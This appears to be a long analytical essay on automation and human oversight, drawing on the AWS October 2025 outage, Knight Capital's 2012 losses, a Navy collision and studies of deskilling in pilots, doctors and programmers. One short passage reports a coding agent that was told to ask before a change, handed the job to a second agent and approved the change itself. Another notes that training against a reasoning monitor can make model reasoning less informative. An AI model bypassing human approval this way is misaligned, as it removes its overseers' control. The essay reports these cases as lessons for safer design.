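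Curtains would be a poor idea in a plant where shortcuts are dangerous. Bernstein's workers also cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and a count of defect-free units would not include any damage that appeared months later. Rasmussen describes a drift towards an accident through small shortcuts like this, none of which does visible harm. The aircraft carrier crews that Rochlin and colleagues studied had less reason to hide problems, because superiors did not punish sailors for false alarms.

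Adaptation is harder to detect than overload because the display looks clear and the figures look good. It also occurs in AI models as well as people. Researchers have found that training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

### When more information helps

More information would have helped operators in several of these cases. At Three Mile Island they needed to know the valve's real position. At Milford Haven they needed a view of the whole process, and the grid operators in Spain needed live data on reactive power. The warning about odd apartments and the production counts behind the curtain both added information to the screen.

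These additions all measure the thing itself rather than a command, a target or somebody's report of it, and they help the reader decide what to do next. Simkute and colleagues mention a survey in which programmers' main complaint about AI assistants was not knowing which part of their code the assistant had relied on. That information would probably help them more than a general account of how the model works, because they would know where to check. Similarly, the robots in Liu and colleagues' experiment were easy to follow because their movement showed which object they were heading for.

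The price experiments also suggest that people should look at a case before they see the computer's advice, at least when a mistake would be serious. This takes longer, so an operator with only a few seconds to act cannot do it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until somebody asks for them, and having a second model flag unusual cases. They tested neither idea, and the second has a base-rate problem. If most flags are false, people will learn to ignore them as they ignore other alarms.

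The evidence therefore supports only part of Parameswaran's second step, in which more data and better algorithms weaken the operator's feedback. More data can weaken feedback, but in most of these cases better-chosen data would have improved it. His argument is stronger as a description of what companies tend to do, because adding an alarm takes an afternoon, while finding out which existing alarms to remove requires someone to understand the plant.

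A company can test a new display in a simulator by giving it to half of its operators. The trial has to include cases in which the automation or a sensor is wrong, and the company should count how many of these errors each group catches. Asking operators whether they like the display or feel they understand the system would not be enough. If the apartment study had used only ordinary apartments, the transparent two-feature model would have looked like an improvement, because people could predict its output better and their own estimates were about as good as with a black box.

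## What happens to diagnosis and repair when a system is opaque

An operator who notices that something is wrong still has to find the part at fault, explain what it did, act, and check whether the action helped. People move back and forth between these stages, and someone who does well at one can fail at the next.

Opacity interferes with each stage of diagnosis and repair. Operators may not notice a fault while an automatic controller is compensating for it. They may look in the wrong place because the symptoms appear somewhere else, as when a blocked log collector slowed down a healthy server in the incident that SNAFUcatchers described. To explain a fault, they have to know how the system can behave, including under rules that apply only in rare circumstances. To choose an action, they have to predict its effect with the same mental model that failed to predict the fault.

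Engineers have more trouble judging the effect of a repair when software is changing the system at the same time. Suppose an engineer halves the traffic to a failing website, an automatic system adds six servers a minute later, and the site recovers. If the engineer attributes the recovery to the traffic cut and removes the extra servers to save money, the site may fail again.

Reed, who manages incidents for a living, points out in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* that on-call engineers often arrive after automation has already tried to fix the problem. They then have to work out what the automation did as well as what originally went wrong. Like Norman's autopilot, most automation doesn't report what it is doing, and engineers can't redirect it as they could a colleague. Reed adds that the same automation script looks perfectly predictable when people study it calmly afterwards.

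### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began to disrupt most of its services in Northern Virginia, its most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened in unusual detail. All times below are Pacific.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. To connect to it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's address book, and gets back the addresses of machines that distribute incoming requests. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and uses software to update them, because machines constantly join, leave and break down. A component called the planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Components called enactors copy the plans into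 DNS. AWS runs three enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, so that updates can continue if one fails.

Two of the enactors, here called A and B, got in each other's way:

1. A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and started to apply it to a long list of addresses.
2. Unusual delays held A up. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans.
3. B took one of the newest plans, applied it quickly to the whole list, and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
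4. A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced B's plan with its old one. A had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. DNS was now using that plan, so every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first. Each rule was sensible by itself. A single enactor could not have got into this race, but the updates would have stopped if it had broken down. The case fits Parameswaran's fifth step well, since spare components and a clean-up rule interacted to cause a failure that neither would have caused alone. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three enactors from applying a new plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

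DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 PM. By 12:38 AM, engineers had traced the problem to its DNS records. By 1:15 they had made temporary repairs that brought back some of their own tools, which the outage had also broken. They had restored all the records by 2:25. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded saved copies of the empty record, so anyone who tested the repair at 2:30 might have concluded that it had failed.

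### A failure that outlasted its cause

DynamoDB's recovery exposed a different problem in EC2, which rents out virtual computers. A program that manages EC2's physical servers holds a "lease" on each one and must renew it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since midnight. Virtual computers already running kept working normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

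When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. Many requests expired before it could complete them and went back into the queue. To see why it could not catch up, suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager handles 100 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and 5,000 are waiting. It completes the first 500 in time. Every later request has expired by the time its turn comes and rejoins the end of a queue that is now 45 minutes long, so the manager works at full capacity without completing any more. Emptying the queue and then admitting no more than 100 requests a minute would let it complete the remaining 4,500 in 45 minutes.

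AWS's engineers did roughly this, but they had to work it out during the outage, because the situation had "no established operational recovery procedure". They tried several other measures, which AWS does not name. At 4:14 AM they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

Engineers call a failure metastable when it continues after its trigger has gone. Finding the original fault does little to end such a failure. Repairing DynamoDB's records, for example, did not empty the queue. In Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash recalls a conference speaker who said that his team had "stumbled upon" solutions to metastable failures. When she asked how, the answer was essentially that some very capable people had turned up and worked it out.

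The backlog then moved to a network system that had to send settings to each new virtual computer, so from 6:21 AM new machines often started without a working connection. Another service, the Network Load Balancer, spreads customers' traffic over many machines and removes any that fail a health check. It was now checking new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed one check, passed the next, and went in and out of service. The extra work slowed the checking system, which set off an automatic failover that removed still more healthy capacity.

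Connection errors had begun at 5:30 AM. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and resolved the errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 PM, more than 14 hours after it began. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning for service to recover. Redshift's software had taken machines with expired credentials out of use to replace them, but EC2 could not start the replacements.

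Engineers located the original fault in 50 minutes, about 6 per cent of the event, even though some of their tools were broken. This counts against a simple version of the backfire thesis, in which nobody can find out what has gone wrong. The automation was also necessary, because nobody could maintain hundreds of thousands of changing records by hand. The engineers had more trouble with the recovery, which put the system into conditions that almost never occur in normal operation. AWS has since said that it is building tests that exercise EC2's recovery process.

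### How often people have to step in

AWS's repair needed people at every stage. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) examined how common this is using the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports of software incidents. A search for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm" produced 459 candidates. Nash coded what automation had done in each incident, such as detecting the fault, contributing to it or hindering the repair, and kept 189 for the final analysis. People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of these incidents.

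The share of reported incidents in which people had to step in can't show how often automation fails, because companies don't publish reports about faults that their software repaired before anyone noticed. Suppose one company's automation fixes 9,900 of 10,000 faults and another's fixes 100 of 200, and the remaining 100 at each company become incidents. If people have to step in for 75 of those incidents at each company, the share is 75 per cent at both. But people dealt with fewer than 1 in 100 of all the faults at the first company and more than a third at the second.

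Companies also choose which incidents to write about, and probably write more about the ones that surprised them. The study has no comparison group, and without automation, people would have to resolve every incident. Nash's figure is good evidence against expecting automation to make on-call engineers unnecessary, but much weaker evidence that automation has made their job harder. The share of incidents in which automation hindered the repair would be more useful for testing that second claim.

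### Is diagnosis getting harder?

Spiros Xanthos, who heads a company that sells AI tools for resolving incidents, argues in Stack Overflow's *Observability and human intuition in an AI world* (2026) that AI-written code has made live systems harder than ever to run. Forrester's *Beware The Automation Paradox* reports that the mean time to restore service had been gradually rising at a few of the consultancy's large, competent clients, although they had invested in reducing it.

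This kind of rise can mean that automation is working. Suppose a company has 80 easy incidents a year that take half an hour each, and 20 hard ones that take five hours each. New software then fixes 70 of the easy ones before anybody is called.

| | Easy incidents | Hard incidents | Total repair time | Mean per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 140 hours | 1.4 hours |
| After | 10 | 20 | 105 hours | 3.5 hours |

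The mean has more than doubled, although customers lose less time and no fault has become harder to diagnose. The same thing may have happened to Forrester's clients, or their systems may have become more opaque, and the average doesn't show which.

Mean time to repair (MTTR) is also very noisy. More than half of the incidents in the VOID were over within two hours, InfoQ reports, but a few lasted far longer. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) warns that when a few long incidents cause most of the downtime, the average of a sample can be a poor guide to the true average. The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how much one incident can matter. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put availability at 99.84 per cent over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95 per cent over five years. That makes about 14 hours of downtime in the last year and 22 hours over all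 five. Roughly two-thirds of the downtime therefore came in the last year, and the October outage alone could account for nearly all of that year's total.

*Incident Metrics in SRE*, by Davidovič at Google, used simulations to show that mean repair times are poorly suited to tracking trends. *Measuring Incident Duration*, by jabenninghoff, used another simulation to estimate how many incidents a company would need to detect a change in how long they last. Half of the simulated incidents lasted less than about 70 minutes, and one in twenty lasted more than nine hours. The test compared typical durations on a logarithmic scale so that a few very long incidents could not dominate. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after, it detected a 10 per cent improvement only about 8 per cent of the time. Detecting it reliably took about 4,000 incidents in each group, or 80 years of records at a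 company with 100 incidents a year. With 100 in each group, however, the test detected a halving of duration 97 per cent of the time.

On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is as easy to detect as a halving. If repairs took 10 per cent longer each year, they would take nearly twice as long after seven years. A company would probably detect the change if it compared its first year with its eighth, but it could not do so from one year to the next.

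Companies could learn more by recording when engineers noticed each fault, when they located it, when they first took an action that worked, and when service returned. AWS's account gives several of these times, so readers can tell that locating the DNS fault was not the main delay. A company could also count how often engineers' first explanation was wrong and how many actions they had to undo. If opacity is growing, these counts should rise even for faults that look simple in hindsight.

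Planting faults deliberately, as in chaos engineering, would give a fairer comparison over time. A company could plant the same twenty faults every two years, each time with on-call engineers new to them, and measure how long the engineers took to locate each one. The automation would no longer determine which faults reached people, so the selection effect in the table would disappear. These times would also vary less because the faults would stay the same. Halving their spread on a logarithmic scale cuts the number of cases needed to a quarter.

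### Knight Capital's rollback

Slow diagnosis leaves the system no worse than it was, but a repair based on a wrong explanation can multiply the damage. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident.

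Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders without end if anything had switched it on.

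In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its old activation flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. The company installed the code over several days, starting with a few servers, which is normally a good precaution. But the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so until then there were presumably no flagged orders to reveal the mistake.

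From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, though anyone who did might have found the wording reassuring.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg and sent out new orders continuously. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a huge position was building in one of the firm's accounts. They could not find the source quickly because that account collected shares from several places. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong.

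The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to activate Power Peg as well.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

The SEC's order does not explain why the team removed the new code, but it was a reasonable thing to try. When a system fails on the first morning of a new release, the release is the likely cause, and going back to the previous version usually helps. In this case, the new code was the only thing keeping Power Peg from running on those servers.

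To set out the team's options, we can count the loss from one faulty server as 1 unit a minute and assume the flagged orders were spread evenly over the servers. The team can't yet tell whether the new code or the old code is at fault.

| Action | Loss per minute if the new code is at fault | Loss per minute if the old code is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything running | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the new code | 0 | 8 |
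| Disconnect the router | 0 | 0 |

Removing the new code has a lower expected loss than leaving everything alone only if the team is more than seven-eighths sure that the code is to blame. An engineer who was 80 per cent sure would therefore be wrong to remove it, even though it was probably the cause. Disconnecting the router works whether or not the new code is to blame. Knight would have lost some ordinary business by doing so, but it was already losing roughly $10 million a minute.

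The team's best action was to stop the router, which required permission and a procedure. A better diagnosis would have helped but wasn't necessary. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also criticised Knight's response to an October 2011 incident, in which the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices. Knight had made only changes that would prevent the same mistake.

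### Acting before the cause is clear

*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), written by a Google engineer, recommends that every team prepare a few actions that reduce the harm from many kinds of fault, such as going back to an earlier version or moving traffic to another site. Engineers use one of these as soon as users are suffering, even if nobody yet understands the fault, and investigate afterwards. Mace argues that it is much easier to build such tools than to make diagnosis faster, because if people could find problems easily, they would mostly have avoided causing them.

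Mace admits that engineers still have to do some diagnosis before attempting a fix. If a new release is breaking one site and they move its traffic to another, the errors may return half an hour later when the other site gets the same release. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a worse example, a 2016 YouTube outage in which engineers tried to shed some of the system's load and set off a cascade of further failures. Walcer and colleagues conclude that the risk of a remedy should match the severity of the outage.

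Surfing Complexity's *You can’t judge risk in hindsight* (2024) objects that engineers generally don't know during an outage how risky a remedy is. They are gambling, and others call the gamble reckless only if it fails. The criticism is fair and applies to Knight's rollback and to the steps Spain's grid operators took against the voltage swings before the Iberian blackout. But engineers can know beforehand whether they can undo an action, how much of the system it affects, and whether anyone has practised it.

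People can learn from an action with limited harm if they can undo it. AWS's engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 AM and could have switched it on again within minutes if the errors had increased. Returning to an earlier version restores only the program, so it is less reversible than it looks. Knight's old code, for example, no longer suited the orders customers were sending. Mace warns that far too many teams believe they can roll back safely and learn during an outage that they can't.

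Taking a smaller step also helps, because engineers can check the result before going further. Google once changed a setting in YouTube's caching system everywhere at once and took the service down for 13 minutes. Walcer and colleagues think a gradual rollout would have let engineers catch the mistake before it had effects worldwide. If Knight had removed the new code from one server and waited, two servers would have been faulty instead of eight. The team would still have needed to see each server's output separately, since the delayed total on their screen might not have shown the difference in time.

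Throttling, which means limiting the rate of incoming work, gives an overloaded system time to recover. It got EC2's lease managers moving again after other measures had failed, but the restarts happened at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Because of the limits, AWS was still rejecting some customers' requests late in the morning, and engineers began to relax them only at 11:23. A system can instead do less work for each request. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an overloaded Google Search looks through a smaller part of its index and still returns good results, and engineers test it beyond its rated capacity to make sure. The load-shedding at YouTube had the same aim, but Walcer and colleagues say an outage is a terrible time to try such a process for the first time.

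Isolation limits how far a fault, or a mistaken repair, can spread. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though changes were slow to pass between those copies and Northern Virginia. But the isolation was incomplete, and for about an hour and a half some Redshift users around the world could not run queries because a defect made the software consult a service in Northern Virginia. AWS's customer support system moved to another region as planned, but a part that looked up account details then returned invalid answers, which locked out legitimate users. The support system had been designed to handle no response from that part, but not an invalid one.

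Walcer and colleagues also want every risky change to have a "big red button", a simple action that reverses or stops it. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer responsible unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread. Unplugging a computer is an improvised fix that works only if someone thinks of it in time and the change still depends on that computer.

The button and the tools people use to coordinate pressing it have to work when everything else is broken. In February 2017 a fault at Google logged millions of people out of their accounts, and the engineers had planned to manage such incidents over Google's own chat and video services. AWS had a similar problem with its internal tools. Software can also bypass a safeguard that depends on human approval. Reed describes an engineer who told an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude, to ask before changing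 a phrase. The agent gave the job to a second agent and then approved the change itself. A safer design would have blocked the change until the engineer approved it through a channel that neither agent could use.

Automation can also apply the remedy, which saves time when the signal is clear. Walcer and colleagues recommend this after a March 2023 networking failure that took six days to resolve. When the signal is unclear, an automatic remedy can make matters worse, as AWS's failover did. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The software will still act on false readings, but it will do less damage before people can intervene.

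Stopping an automated system is safe only if the system is safe once stopped. A trading router can be disconnected with little harm, and staff at the Milford Haven refinery should have shut their unit down, but an aircraft can't safely be stopped in flight. Switching off a safeguard is more dangerous than switching off the process it protects. AWS's engineers turned off a protective system that was reacting to false readings, and service recovered, but when operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps, the core melted. The operators could have reversed this at any time, but they believed from their instrument readings that it was working.

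## Can people regain the skill and control they gave up?

Parameswaran doubted that a heavily automated company could reverse its automation in an orderly way, because people lose skills and other parts of the system come to rely on the automation. These problems need different remedies, since retraining operators doesn't help when equipment cannot work without the controller.

### What airline pilots forget

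Bainbridge wrote that manual skill fades without practice, but some parts fade much faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, and all had learned to fly by hand. A second pilot carried out their orders but volunteered no advice.

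The pilots first flew a stored route with and without the autopilot. While descending towards the airport, they missed 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet when flying by hand, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble climbing away from an abandoned landing, straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 14 of 64 cases. Casner and colleagues judged these skills rusty but largely intact, although only two pilots ever practised with all the aids off.

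The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it, three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no such errors. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who stopped flying for four months also kept their handling skills but forgot procedures.

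Casner and colleagues also planted three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. In one, every airspeed reading was wrong. All 16 pilots noticed and 15 worked out the problem. But 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, which the pilot of Air France 447 failed to do, but only five added thrust.

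The study can't show that automation caused the lapses, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began using it and there was no comparison group that had kept navigating by hand. The best clue to the cause is that the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when it was not. Those whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors. Supervising without paying attention may erode skill, or absent-minded pilots may simply make more mistakes.

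The experiment also measured how much skill the pilots had left, but not how quickly they could have regained the rest. The speed of recovery matters more to a company considering a return to manual work.

### Three months with a polyp detector

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the software was introduced with their unaided work in the three months after.

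| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, so they had already acquired the skill.

The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. A review of 20 trials found that this kind of software adds about 8 percentage points to the detection rate. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 36 per cent, but it was lower than the earlier rate without AI. After Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of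 examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, or their new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each examination took.

Even if the AI caused the drop in detection, three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades, especially as the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on such software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. In that case, their detection rate might recover soon after a clinic permanently removed the software, but the study did not track this.

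A longer study found no decline. Okumura and others followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better even without the software, and the rest stayed about the same, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study. The team included developers of the software, so the result should be treated with caution, but three years is a much better test of forgetting than three months.

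### Skills that people never acquire

The pilots and doctors had skills to recover, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. A random half could consult an AI chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

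The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to work out what caused them, while the typical AI user had run into one.

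Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
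| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as people without AI. But these groups were tiny and people chose their own method, so better programmers may have chosen to ask only about concepts. The random assignment supports only the overall gap between people with and without AI.

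That gap may not last, since the programmers took the quiz right after the tasks. They also had little reason to learn Trio, because they received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible. Although Anthropic calls them mostly junior, more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they already knew how to program and failed to learn only one library. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, because programmers have less to do when using them than when using a chat window.

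Other trials have found both harm and benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better on a later test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews such trials, reports that the gains went mostly to students who had the AI explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help made later unaided work worse, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

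Managers cannot tell what people have learned by looking at work done with AI. Tests without AI are more informative. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did alone afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those on the rosters of elite contests. Qualifying for such contests may have filtered out people who had let AI replace their practice.

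For a company that wants to return to manual operation, the difference between lost skill and skill never acquired depends largely on who is left to teach. Suppose an automated plant has 90 operators with 30-year careers. Three retire each year, and their replacements learn only to supervise. Twenty years after automation, 30 operators can still run the plant by hand. If each can train two colleagues a year, the other 60 will be ready in a year. After 28 years only six are left, and they can train about 18 people before the last of them retires. Some of those 18 could teach in turn, but the plant has much less room for error. The difficulty of going back rises slowly for decades and then quickly, which is a plausible version of Parameswaran's threshold. Managers could put off that threshold indefinitely by teaching a few newcomers each year to run the plant by hand.

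### The throttles of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was steering and controlling the engines from a touchscreen console. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain noticed that the helmsman was having trouble doing both and ordered a second sailor at another console to take over the throttles. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman believed that it had failed. The throttles were no longer linked, so the second sailor then slowed only one of the two propellers, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

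The steering had worked throughout. In findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that pressing an emergency button on the console would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The board blamed poor training and oversight, and found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the Navy's technical manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust in the mode the ship was using.

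That mode was "backup manual", which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The crew therefore had less automation than usual but the same complicated screens. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering, the more automated mode, except in an emergency. It also recommended better training for the crews.

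The Navy also surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who said the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex". The Navy planned to start installing physical throttles in the summer of 2020, using something close to a kit, on every destroyer that had the touchscreen version. A lever shows its setting to anyone who looks at or touches it. It resembles the talkative co-pilot that Norman wanted because a second sailor can see what the first has done.

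The announcement gave no price for the kits. The NTSB put the damage to the ship at more than $100 million, so even expensive kits could have been worth buying if they prevented one such accident. The work took time, and *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from another destroyer training on the new throttles in May 2023, almost four years after the announcement. During a gradual changeover, sailors who move between ships may find levers on one bridge and screens on the next.

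The survey shows that crews wanted levers, but a fall in errors would be stronger evidence. The Navy could have compared errors on ships that already had levers with errors on ships still waiting for them.

This reversal was fairly easy because it changed the controls and left the computerised bridge system in place. Most Navy vessels also still used mechanical throttles, according to the NTSB report as quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, so the Navy had not lost the knowledge of how to build and use them. Parameswaran could fairly point out that the Navy asked its crews about the screens only after fatal collisions, but pressure to restore physical controls can also come without a disaster. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, will give its top rating only to cars with physical controls for certain essential functions, as Goedicke and colleagues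 note.

### Practising while the autopilot stays on

Airlines have tried to restore pilots' skill without removing any automation. American and European regulators now require upset training, which prepares pilots for an aircraft that pitches, rolls or slows far outside its normal range. Some airlines also encourage pilots to fly by hand more often.

A rough calculation suggests that airlines can afford extra practice. If an airline with 5,000 pilots gave each two-person crew two more hours in the simulator every year, it would need 5,000 simulator hours, which one machine could provide by running 14 hours a day. The pilots would spend a total of 10,000 hours on it. Pilots in Casner and colleagues' study flew an average of 623 hours a year, so the airline would lose the flying time of about 16 pilots, or 0.3 per cent of its pilots. Instructors and travel would cost extra.

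It is harder to tell whether the training works. Loss-of-control accidents have become much rarer since the early 2010s, but the automatic limits on newer aircraft may be the reason. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults at their airline handled the planted faults no better than the others. They suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar faults, which would not prepare pilots for new ones. But only seven of the 16 pilots reported such practice, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

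Casner and colleagues also suggested having pilots follow the flight more actively while the computer navigates. This would need no simulator, but they doubted whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. They also warned that their reassuring result on hand-flying might not hold for pilots who did less hand-flying in their initial training. If an airline shortened that training to save money, its pilots would lack the skill from the start instead of losing it over time.

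### What else relies on the automation

Skilled operators may still be unable to take over if other things have come to depend on the controller. Suppose a water company's pipes burst above 10 bar. Operators working by hand can keep the pressure within 3 bar of a target, so they aim for 6 bar and never exceed 9. An automatic controller keeps it within half a bar, so the company raises the target to 9, which lets developers build taller blocks of flats without installing pumps. When the operators take back control years later, they are as skilled as before, but the pressure now swings as high as 12 bar and the pipes burst.

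The company can still go back if the tall buildings get pumps first, and it then lowers the pressure target to 6 bar before switching off the controller. However, the developers would be responsible for the pumps and may refuse to pay for them. Parameswaran thought that people use up a safety margin by taking more risk. Here the people taking the risk include some who have never heard of the controller, and their number grows every year.

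Air traffic control depends on autopilots in a similar way. In most of the world, controllers now keep high-altitude aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, on condition that each aircraft can hold its height automatically. Controllers can give an aircraft more room if its autopilot fails, but the airspace could not safely hold as much traffic if every crew switched off its autopilot on the same day.

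Returning to an older method safely therefore starts with finding out what relies on the automation and reducing that reliance. Knight Capital's engineers removed their new code without knowing that only that code kept an old function from running. A company can look for such connections by switching off the controller at one site for an hour when demand is low. It should also go back one site at a time, so that a mistake does limited damage and the automation remains available. The old method must still work, as the earlier software did for the Boeing 777 after Flight 124.

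Some jobs are too fast or too large for people to do. After the October 2025 outage, Amazon could switch off the software that managed DynamoDB's DNS records, but only while it fixed the fault.

### How far the evidence goes

"Almost impossible to reverse" is too strong as a general claim. Experienced pilots keep much of their handling skill for years, the Navy brought back its levers, and Boeing's airline customers reinstalled older software within weeks. But the Navy replaced only a control panel and the airlines only a program, and neither returned to the older division of labour that Parameswaran had in mind. Known reversals are also a biased sample, because a company that found it couldn't go back would probably not announce it.

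People may also refuse to give up a tool that makes their work easier. In the first pilot study for Shen and Tamkin's trial, about 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25 per cent still did.

A trial could show whether doctors regain lost skill. A health service could remove polyp software from randomly chosen clinics for six months while the others kept using it on alternate days, then compare unaided examinations in the two groups. The trial would need at least 800 examinations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a recovery from 22.4 to 28.4 per cent. Recovery within days would suggest that the doctors had merely stopped concentrating, while a slower recovery would suggest that they had to relearn something.

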